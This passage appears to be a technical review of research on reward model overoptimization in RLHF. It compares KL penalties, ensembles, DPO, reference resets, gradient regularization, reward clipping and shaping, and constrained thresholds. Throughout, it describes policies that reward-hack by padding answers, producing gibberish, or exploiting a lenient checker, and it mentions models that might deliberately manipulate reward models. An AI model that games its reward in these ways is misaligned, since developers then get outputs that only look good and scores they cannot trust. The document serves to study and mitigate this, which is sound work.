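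1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers, writes two responses to the same instruction.
2. The gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, scores both, and the response with the higher score wins the comparison.
3. After 100,000 such comparisons, the researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on 90,000 of them and keep the rest for validation. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
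4. PPO trains the policy on the proxy's scores. In separate experiments, best-of-n sampling picks the response that the proxy scores highest.
5. The gold model scores the results throughout, but training never uses those scores.

The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n sampling picked with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

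| Responses sampled | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Harder selection replaced the right answer with fluent wrong ones. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored "pothole" above "sponge". Results for single questions like this one are noisy, and clear trends appear only in averages over many questions.

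### The curve and its peak

Under PPO, the average gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues call the two constants α and β, but their β has no connection with the KL coefficient. The constant a describes the early gain, and b how strongly overoptimization erodes it.

The slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d. It reaches zero, and the true reward peaks, at

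d = exp(a/b − 1).

At the peak, the gold score is b × d. For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL of 20 nats. The gold score there is 0.90, so the average response is 0.9 standard deviations better than at the start. The curve returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, at a KL of 148 nats, so a policy trained that far is no better than the initial one.

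On this curve, stopping too early loses less than stopping too late by the same factor. Whatever the curve's constants, a policy at a quarter of the ideal KL has 85% of the peak gain, and one at four times the ideal KL has 61%.

For PPO, one value of the coefficient a fitted all the proxy sizes, while the coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If b in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak rises from 0.90 to 1.55 and moves from 20 to 106 nats. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

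More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

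Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted best. It can't hold close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite. The formula for best-of-n sampling, d × (a − b × d), has stronger support. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They had no comparable success with the proxy scores, which are usually the only scores developers have.

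They also used the PPO formula to estimate how much it would help to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons. If k successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. In the example, a second reward model would add 0.62 at the old peak. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from one reward model to the next, which the experiments did not test.

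### Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

All of these PPO runs had a KL coefficient of zero. Gao and colleagues then varied the coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold score against KL distance from the initial policy, a penalised run followed the same curve as an unpenalised one, but it moved along the curve more slowly and converged partway. The researchers concluded that the penalty affected the true reward much as early stopping does.

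If a penalised run settles before the true reward peaks, the penalty has prevented the later decline. But a developer could have reached the same true reward by stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL. Choosing β well and choosing when to stop both require knowing roughly where the peak is.

The penalised and unpenalised policies still differ, since the penalised ones scored higher on the proxy at any given KL. The theory predicts this, because the optimum under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL. Some of an unpenalised policy's divergence comes from changes that don't raise the proxy reward. Two policies with the same average gold score could well also differ in variety or in which exploits they use, but Gao and colleagues did not compare their text.

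The larger gap between proxy and gold scores also means that a developer who watches only the proxy would be more misled by a penalised run than by an unpenalised one at the same KL. Gao and colleagues said they left the penalty out of the other experiments because of this gap.

They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They had mostly used default PPO settings, and ratio clipping was already slowing the policy's drift. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

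### Noisy labels and several reward models

The gold model's comparisons contained no random errors, whereas human labelers often disagree in at least a quarter of cases. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and reversed 25% of the labels in many runs. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and its gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion.

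With a single 44-million-parameter proxy reward model and noisy labels, a KL coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but substantially reduced the true reward. A coefficient of 0.01 gave the highest final true reward, even though it was too weak to prevent a decline during training.

Some of the text from single-proxy runs at 0.01 was clearly degenerate. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy gave the right answer and then filled most of a page with variations on "It is a major hub for a variety of airlines". The proxy had apparently learned to reward length regardless of content.

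Coste and colleagues' remedy was to train five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Take two responses, with a multiple of 0.5:

| Scores from the five proxies | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

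The mean scores the two responses equally, although the second response's average depends on one outlying proxy. The other two rules rank the response on which the proxies agree higher.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, these two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward, and the scores held up when the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the variance-penalised policy's responses higher than those of the single-proxy policies in 63% of comparisons.

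Unlike a KL penalty, a penalty on disagreement applies only where the reward is uncertain, which is probably why such a small KL coefficient was enough alongside it. But it can miss errors that the proxies share. All five learn from the same comparisons, so if labelers favour long answers, all five scores will likely rise together and the variance will stay low.

Validation loss did not reliably predict which proxies would overoptimise. In the best-of-n experiments, the proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence to the contrary, that proxies with equal validation loss are about equally robust to optimisation.

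### Overoptimization without a reward model

Developers can also train a policy on human comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the closed-form optimum under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives β ln(policy/reference) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer response A to response B as

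σ( β ln(π(A)/ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/ref(B)) ),

where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the recorded choices. The KL penalty is present only implicitly, through β.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts. All three methods' win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many of the runs with a weak KL constraint performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

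Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO curve. The results are good evidence for a peak but don't establish the exact shape of the curve. The peak is also hard to locate precisely, because with 256 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

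A method derived from a KL penalty can drift this far because its loss depends only on responses that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. The data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. Any policy that gives those two responses equal probability minimizes the loss. A policy with probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98% therefore has the same loss as the reference model, even though its KL divergence from that model is 4.4 nats and it nearly always produces a response that no labeler saw.

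DPO with a length penalty still overoptimised, perhaps more than standard DPO. The accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on held-out comparisons was only weakly related to its win rate. Developers who use these methods can't rely on β alone to prevent overoptimisation, and need to evaluate checkpoints within the first pass through the data.

### Reference resets against a fixed penalty

Ackermann and colleagues found that one schedule of KL penalties achieved a higher true reward than another at the same distance from the starting model, so the true reward does not depend on that distance alone. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. One set of GRPO runs had a fixed KL penalty, and the other reset the reference model at intervals, usually every 200 steps. The researchers tuned β for each set.

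| Model | Supervised start | Fixed KL penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries by 8 to 16 points in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth, where the fixed penalty already did very well. The smaller Pythia model trained with resets scored higher than the larger one trained with a fixed penalty.

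For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried six fixed values of β between 0.03 and 0.08, and none reached the gold scores that resets achieved at a similar KL. Lowering β in stages, on a schedule meant to give the same optimum as the resets, worked better than a constant β but still did not match the resets. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and one without had similar proxy scores, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have had little reason to choose either.

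Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to what happens between resets. Just after a reset, the gradient (the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the reward fastest, and how fast it rises) becomes large, and the proxy reward climbs quickly before leveling off. If training continues past that point, the gradient shrinks, and the proxy's predictions about the policy's own responses agree better with the gold model. Resets therefore take a lot of compute, because much of the benefit comes from steps during which the proxy reward barely changes.

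### Gradient regularization

This explanation suggests penalising large gradients directly, which gradient regularization does by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective. The idea is that a real improvement in quality should survive small changes to the policy, whereas an exploit often sits on a narrow peak where a slight change to the policy changes the score a lot. The method steers training towards broader peaks without limiting the policy's distance from the reference model.

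Each update takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the proxy reward as usual.
2. Move the parameters by that gradient times a tiny number, ε, and compute the gradient again, reusing the same responses.
3. Divide the change in the gradient by ε, and subtract a multiple of the result from the original gradient.

Suppose the policy has a single parameter, and the slope of the reward is 2 and increases by 3 for every unit that the parameter moves. With a multiple of 0.1, the update shrinks from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 1.4. If the slope decreases at the same rate instead, the update grows to 2.6. Updates are therefore smaller where the reward is getting steeper, as at the foot of a sharp peak, and larger where it is levelling off.

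Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and stopped every run early based on its win rate.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint except early stopping | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
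| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In these results, the KL penalty added between 4 and 9 points even though every run had early stopping. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a KL penalty amounts to early stopping, because the penalty should then have added nothing.

Gradient regularization's lead is less secure. At 3B the researchers tried only two values of β and one strength of gradient regularization, so a better-tuned KL penalty might close some of the gap. At 1.5B they repeated the whole process three times, including the supervised training and the reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. It beat resets twice and lost to them once, in the repeat with the most accurate reward model. A given method's win rate varied far more than this between repeats, with the KL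 penalty's ranging from 25.1% to 38.5%.

However, gradient regularization did worse than a fixed KL penalty in a smaller set of runs with Pythia 1B on the Reddit summaries, which Ackermann and colleagues used to check details of the implementation. The best run with gradient regularization reached 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. Each setting had only one run, and the runs may have been shorter, but they give no evidence that gradient regularization is the better choice on that task.

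The supporting theory is also incomplete. It assumes that actions vary continuously, whereas tokens are discrete, and it doesn't cover exploits that occupy a broad peak in the reward. If a reward model gives every long answer a bonus, a policy that pads its answers would probably be quite stable under small changes, so the method wouldn't discourage it.

### When the penalty helps and when it hurts

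A KL penalty can help on one kind of prompt and hurt on another within the same training run. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained four models on a roughly even mixture of prompts that ask for help and prompts that test whether the model avoids harm. Their method, InfoRM, compresses each response inside the reward model so that, ideally, only features relevant to human preference remain.

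The published tables compare policies trained with a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty, against the InfoRM policy but not against each other. The figures below are the share of comparisons each policy won against the InfoRM policy, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties counted as half a win.

| Model | Helpfulness, no KL | Helpfulness, KL | Harmlessness, no KL | Harmlessness, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
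| Llama 2 7B | 27.7% | 22.8% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.8% | 24.5% | 18.7% | 51.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 19.3% | 20.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 26.3% | 18.1% | 54.1% |

The KL penalty helped every model on the harmlessness prompts, by 25 to 36 points, but on the helpfulness prompts it helped two models and hurt two. Miao and colleagues found the harmlessness prompts more prone to reward hacking, and excessive caution was one of the patterns they looked for. This may explain the difference, because keeping a policy near its starting point can prevent it from learning to refuse everything.

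They also added a KL penalty to InfoRM. Measured by comparison with a third policy, this lowered the score on helpfulness prompts by 11 to 20 points, depending on the model, and raised it on harmlessness prompts by 6 to 10. Because InfoRM is harder to hack, the penalty had less hacking to prevent, but it still limited improvement. Such indirect comparisons can mislead, because a policy may do well against one opponent but not another. However, the pattern was the same for all four models.

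### Why the results on KL disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they compare different things. Gao and colleagues compared whole curves and found that a penalty did not raise them, while other experiments compare only the final policies. In *Correlated Proxies*, for example, unpenalised training ended far below the base policy and KL-penalised training ended slightly above it. Both findings can be true, since a penalty may prevent a decline late in a long run without improving on the run's best checkpoint. A team that evaluates checkpoints during training therefore needs the penalty much less than one that trains for a fixed number of steps.

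That doesn't explain the AlpacaFarm result, where the KL penalty helped even with early stopping. The training algorithm may partly explain why the results differ. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs used PPO, whose ratio clipping slowed the policy's drift. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so ratio clipping had no effect, and their unrestrained runs lacked this limit on drift.

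The experiments also applied the KL penalty differently. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues put it in the reward, while Ackermann and colleagues put it in the loss, using their training library's standard estimate. Shah and colleagues compared combinations of estimate and placement, and the only one with the correct gradient had the penalty in the reward. The experiment in which reference resets beat every fixed β may therefore have used a flawed form of the penalty, and putting the penalty in the reward could narrow the gap.

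The quality of the reward model also matters. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on 90,000 comparisons without random errors, whereas Coste and colleagues found that a single proxy needed a strong penalty after they had reversed a quarter of the labels. Across Ackermann and colleagues' three repeats at 1.5B, the effect of the choice of restraint also varied with the reward model. No value of β in these experiments is a safe default for a new reward model, even on the same task.

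### Limits of a stand-in judge

A gold reward model can miss exploits that people would catch. It often resembles the proxy in its design and training, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. If a policy produces text that both models overrate, the gold score keeps rising and the exploit counts as an improvement. The gold model is also least reliable far from the starting policy, where the text no longer resembles the gold model's training examples. The measured peak could therefore come at the wrong point, most likely too late.

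People sometimes make a different kind of error by preferring a response that only appears to do what they want. A gold-model experiment can't measure this gap between what labelers choose and what they want, because the gold score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their work. They also caution against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

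Judges such as GPT-4 are more independent of the proxy, unless the same judge also labelled the training comparisons, as in the AlpacaFarm experiments.

Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons support the general shape of the curve, a rise followed by a fall. No human comparisons support the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. To test it, people would have to compare penalised and unpenalised policies at the same KL, at several points along the curve, but the later experiments all used a model as the judge.

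## Comparisons of reward clipping and shaping

Padding is the usual test case for methods that change the reward, such as clipping and shaping, because policies trained to be helpful tend to write longer responses, and response length can be measured without a human or model judge. Longer answers can also be better, so the experiments have to separate useful detail from filler.

### Why policies learn to pad

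People only slightly prefer longer answers, but reward models can exaggerate this preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack ranks technical answers by their votes on StackExchange, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both a good response and a deliberately worse one. They then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against these reward models.

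| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last row by sorting responses into 20-token bands and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT the reward hardly rose within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The Stack model's answers were already close to the maximum length, so it had less room to pad them.

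The length bias seems to arise because most comparisons are hard to learn from. The reward models were nearly undecided on most training pairs. When they were confident, they usually favored the longer response, whether they were right or wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward at a chosen target length. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. They preferred policies trained with ordinary PPO in 58%, 58% and 63%. Either longer answers were more useful, or the annotators shared the reward models' bias toward them.

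Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy on RLCD wrote 163 tokens on average instead of 98, but its win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

Length bias also depends on what the reward model is trained to recognise. A reward model trained to recognise harmless responses slightly favoured short ones, perhaps because refusals are short and safe. Training a language model against it did not lengthen the responses, although they eventually began to look strange in other ways.

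### What shorter answers cost

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO, which normally used a KL coefficient of 0.04:

- A stronger KL penalty, with β at 0.12. Larger values kept the training from converging.
- Reward scaling, which subtracts the running mean of the rewards and divides by their running standard deviation, with no cap.
- A length penalty, under which a response twice the target length lost one standard deviation of reward.
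- Omitting long outputs, which replaced responses over a length limit with others from the same batch.

The percentages below are win rates against standard PPO, according to the simulated annotators. A dash means that training failed to raise the reward.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
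| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Omitting long outputs | 127 tokens, 48% | – | – |

Tripling β lost 5 to 7 points on every dataset, and on RLCD it did not shorten the responses. It also did little to shift training towards qualities other than length. The share of the reward gain not due to length rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD.

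Reward scaling did better on WebGPT, where it cut the average output length by 44% with almost no loss in preference. On RLCD, preference fell by 9 points. If the simulated annotators favour long answers, these figures overstate how much worse the policies with shorter outputs became.

The best result came from changing the data. For Stack, the researchers removed preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. The same balancing reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, it left most of the length bias in place.

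### Reward clipping at equal length

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared policies whose answers had the same average length, so that padding alone could not make a policy look better. They trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on prompts from a public set of conversations. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers to 300 new prompts with the original Vicuna's answers. The win score was 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. For each method, they plotted the best score any of its runs reached at each length.

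The PPO grid, which the appendix to *ODIN* lists, had up to 324 combinations of settings, including three learning rates.

| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient, β | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | Without reward clipping, larger values limited length but lowered the win score; with clipping, β mattered little near the starting length |
| Reward limit, c | 2, 4, none | A suitable limit raised the win score near the starting length |
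| Ratio-clipping range | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Without reward clipping, smaller was better, by about 2.5 points; with it, 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2 |
| Responses sampled per round | 32, 64, 256 | Larger rounds led to longer responses |

The limit applied in both directions, so setting c to 2 kept all scores between −2 and 2. Chen and colleagues also tried clipping with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value function. A suitable limit also helped ReMax, but a limit of 1 hindered learning because it removed much of the incentive to find better responses.

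They had hoped to find a simple tuning rule but did not. The best setting for ratio clipping changed when they added reward clipping, and they recommend careful tuning rather than a particular limit. Noise may be part of the problem. With 300 prompts, one policy's win score has a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on the number of ties, so differences of two or three points are hard to confirm.

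A penalty proportional to length also raised the best scores at a given length, but a new reward model raised them more. The model, also called ODIN, has two outputs. Training pushes the first to correlate with length and the second to be uncorrelated with it, while their sum still has to predict people's choices. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output.

ODIN reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred the ODIN-trained policies to ones trained with a length penalty. But when people had chosen the shorter of two responses, ODIN's accuracy was only 45.4%, which was better than the ordinary reward model's 39.3% but below the 50% expected by chance.

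### Moving limits, fixed limits and curves

ODIN removes one known exploit, whereas a bounded reward is meant to limit the gain from any exploit, known or unknown. Fu and colleagues compared both approaches by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. They used about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of AI-rated responses, and repeated the training on 43,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences.

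Without shaping, the policy trained on UltraFeedback ended up writing gibberish. When asked to help with slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". The policy trained on HH-RLHF exploited the reward with more fluent text. When a user wanted to compare the price of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches and resorts for several sentences.

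The table shows the win rates of models trained on UltraFeedback against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses, and the scores are corrected for length. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
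| Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum (Minmax) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Preference as Reward (sigmoid) | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reward model trained to give smaller scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |

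Clipping failed completely here, but the limit moved with the policy's average score and so never capped that average. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues used a fixed ceiling of 5.0, which reduced reward hacking. The unshaped, clipped and log-sigmoid runs all began to deteriorate when the proxy reward reached about 6, a level that Minmax and Preference as Reward never exceeded. A fixed cap would have to be below that level, which developers can find only by measuring the true reward.

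ODIN's failure shows that its protection is narrow. Its policy ended up writing responses about four times as long as the starting model's, even though the reward it trained on was supposed to ignore length and the training code also deducted 0.01 points for every token over 300. A reward model that ignores length on ordinary text may still overrate long gibberish, which is unlike anything in its training data.

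Fu and colleagues state that Preference as Reward beat its competitors by at least five points on AlpacaEval, but their table shows a lead over Minmax of only 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 without it. The lead over WARM, the next best method, was 10 points or more. The table does not include variation between seeds. Preference as Reward also scored 1.4 points higher after the full epoch than at its supposedly best checkpoint, so choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts evidently introduces some error when the model is tested on another.

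### Why the reference response matters

The sigmoid is steepest when the policy's response scores the same as the reference response. At the start of training, both come from the same model, so the policy begins on the steep part of the curve and learns quickly. Without a reference, the raw score can fall on a flat part of the curve, and the win rate was considerably lower. One reference response per prompt worked as well as ten. A curve that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly gave worse results early in training and led to reward hacking later.

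Even with a reference response, the curve levels off later than is ideal. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preference matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8 and then became unreliable. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference, where the sigmoid is still 64% as steep as at its centre. The method therefore slows the policy's move into unreliable scores but doesn't stop it, and the researchers accept that long enough training would probably still end in reward hacking.

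The supporting theorems are less informative than the experiments. One bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, but the experiments used a γ of 1, which makes the bound infinite. The other shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among methods with the same average reward, but it assumes that the reward model's predicted preferences are correct, and reward hacking occurs when they are not.

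GRPO showed no reward hacking in the same setup, with or without the sigmoid. Its win rate fell slightly late in training, but so did the proxy reward. Fu and colleagues attribute the lack of reward hacking to GRPO having no value function for large rewards to destabilise. If they are right, part of the sigmoid's benefit under PPO comes from steadier value estimates, and the sigmoid should help less under GRPO.

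### A wider window for early stopping

Every method in Fu and colleagues' comparison, including PPO without shaping, reached a win rate between 69% and 72% at its best checkpoint. The sigmoid did not produce a better policy than stopping an ordinary PPO run at the right time. It kept the win rate near its peak to the end of the first epoch and through a second, in which Minmax and WARM declined.

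This supports the claim that shaping lengthens the period in which developers can stop training early and still get a good model. The benefit is largest for developers who can't measure the true reward often. With ten checkpoints per epoch, Fu and colleagues could find a good one in every run. A team that checked only the final model would have ended up with anything from a model with a 71% win rate to one that produced gibberish, depending on the method.

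### Thresholds for several rewards

When a policy trains on a sum of several rewards, each may stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) give each reward its own threshold. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. The rewards were METEOR, which measures overlap with the human reply, and a classifier that checked whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question.

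To find the thresholds, they ran PPO on each reward alone, with five seeds and no KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score, which rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all ten runs and used its highest point to set the thresholds at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These thresholds worked better than ones chosen for each reward separately, because the two rewards are correlated.

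In the most successful version, the main objective was to stay close to the starting model, subject to the average of each reward matching its threshold. The program adjusted the weight on each reward during training. The weight on METEOR rose when its average was below 0.23 and fell when the average was above it. If the weight became negative, the policy lost reward for increasing METEOR further, whereas a hard cap would only have stopped rewarding the increase.

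This version scored higher in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights and a KL penalty, and it remained more stable when training ran three times as long. A version that maximised the rewards while keeping them below their thresholds did worse, apparently because its training was less stable.

Finding the thresholds took ten runs of 8 to 10 hours each on one high-end GPU, although the researchers also gave ordinary PPO ten runs to tune its weights. Setting the thresholds 10% too low or too high reduced the final score. A second method searched for thresholds within a single run of about 20 hours by repeatedly measuring the evaluation score and trying new values. It performed well, but its search began close to good thresholds because few pairs were achievable in this task.

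The evaluation score averaged word-overlap and diversity metrics. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it because it peaked and then fell, not because it matched human judgement. The experiment therefore shows that training can hold rewards at known thresholds, but it gives little evidence of whether people would prefer the results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model and again locates the threshold by comparing unpenalised PPO runs with a gold model.

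The thresholds also apply to averages, so a few extreme scores can be enough to meet them. This problem is limited here because METEOR and the intent score can't exceed 1, but a learned reward model's scores may have no upper limit.

### Whether a higher β would do the same

Some of these methods have the same effect as raising the KL coefficient β. Dividing the reward by 10 while leaving the KL penalty unchanged gives the same optimal policy as multiplying β by 10. Minmax divides the reward by the range of scores seen so far. If that range was 10 to 20 points, the β of 0.005 in Fu and colleagues' comparison acted like a β of 0.05 to 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the range, would have raised the effective β far less. This may be why that method collapsed and Minmax did not.

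Fu and colleagues also raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, which reduced reward hacking much as the fixed ceiling did. Their main comparison did not include the higher value, so the 0.1% win rate for unshaped PPO is the result of a very weak penalty.

Unlike a higher β, the sigmoid has an effect that depends on the score. Where the curve is flatter, an extra point of proxy reward offsets less divergence. For each slope, the table gives the fixed β that would produce the same trade-off without shaping, when the actual β is 0.005.

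| Points above the reference response | Slope of the sigmoid | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.75 |

A fixed β of 0.1 would restrain the policy five times as strongly at the start, when the scores are still reliable, and much less strongly at five points above the reference. A hard cap is an extreme form of shaping. It leaves β unchanged below the cap, and above the cap only the KL penalty still affects the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model.

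The other experiments give some support to the idea that a reward cap helps beyond what the KL penalty does. In Chen and colleagues' grid, a larger β on its own made responses shorter but worse, while adding reward clipping improved even the runs with a large β. Singhal and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made responses less preferred on all three datasets, although they report win rates for only one higher value of β.

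Capping the reward stops the policy from learning from differences between good responses. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes an extreme case, a reward of 1 for responses that pass checks on format, length and diversity, and 0 for all others. Padding a response beyond the length limit earns no extra reward, but neither does improving a scene that already passes. With a learned reward model, capping loses little useful information if the highest scores are mostly errors. This was probably true in Fu and colleagues' runs, since the best checkpoints with and without shaping were about equally good.

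## Tasks with checkable answers and known loopholes

When a program can mark answers right or wrong, researchers can compute the true reward for every response instead of relying on a judge. If they also know what the exploit looks like, they can count how often a policy uses it. They can then measure how much exploitation a restraint prevents and any loss of true reward it causes. Moya and colleagues ran GRPO with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. After 320 sampled responses, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern.

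These counts cover only the exploits researchers know about. In many experiments the researchers planted the loophole themselves, and it may be easier to find than the flaws in a real training environment.

### One set of problems, two kinds of reward

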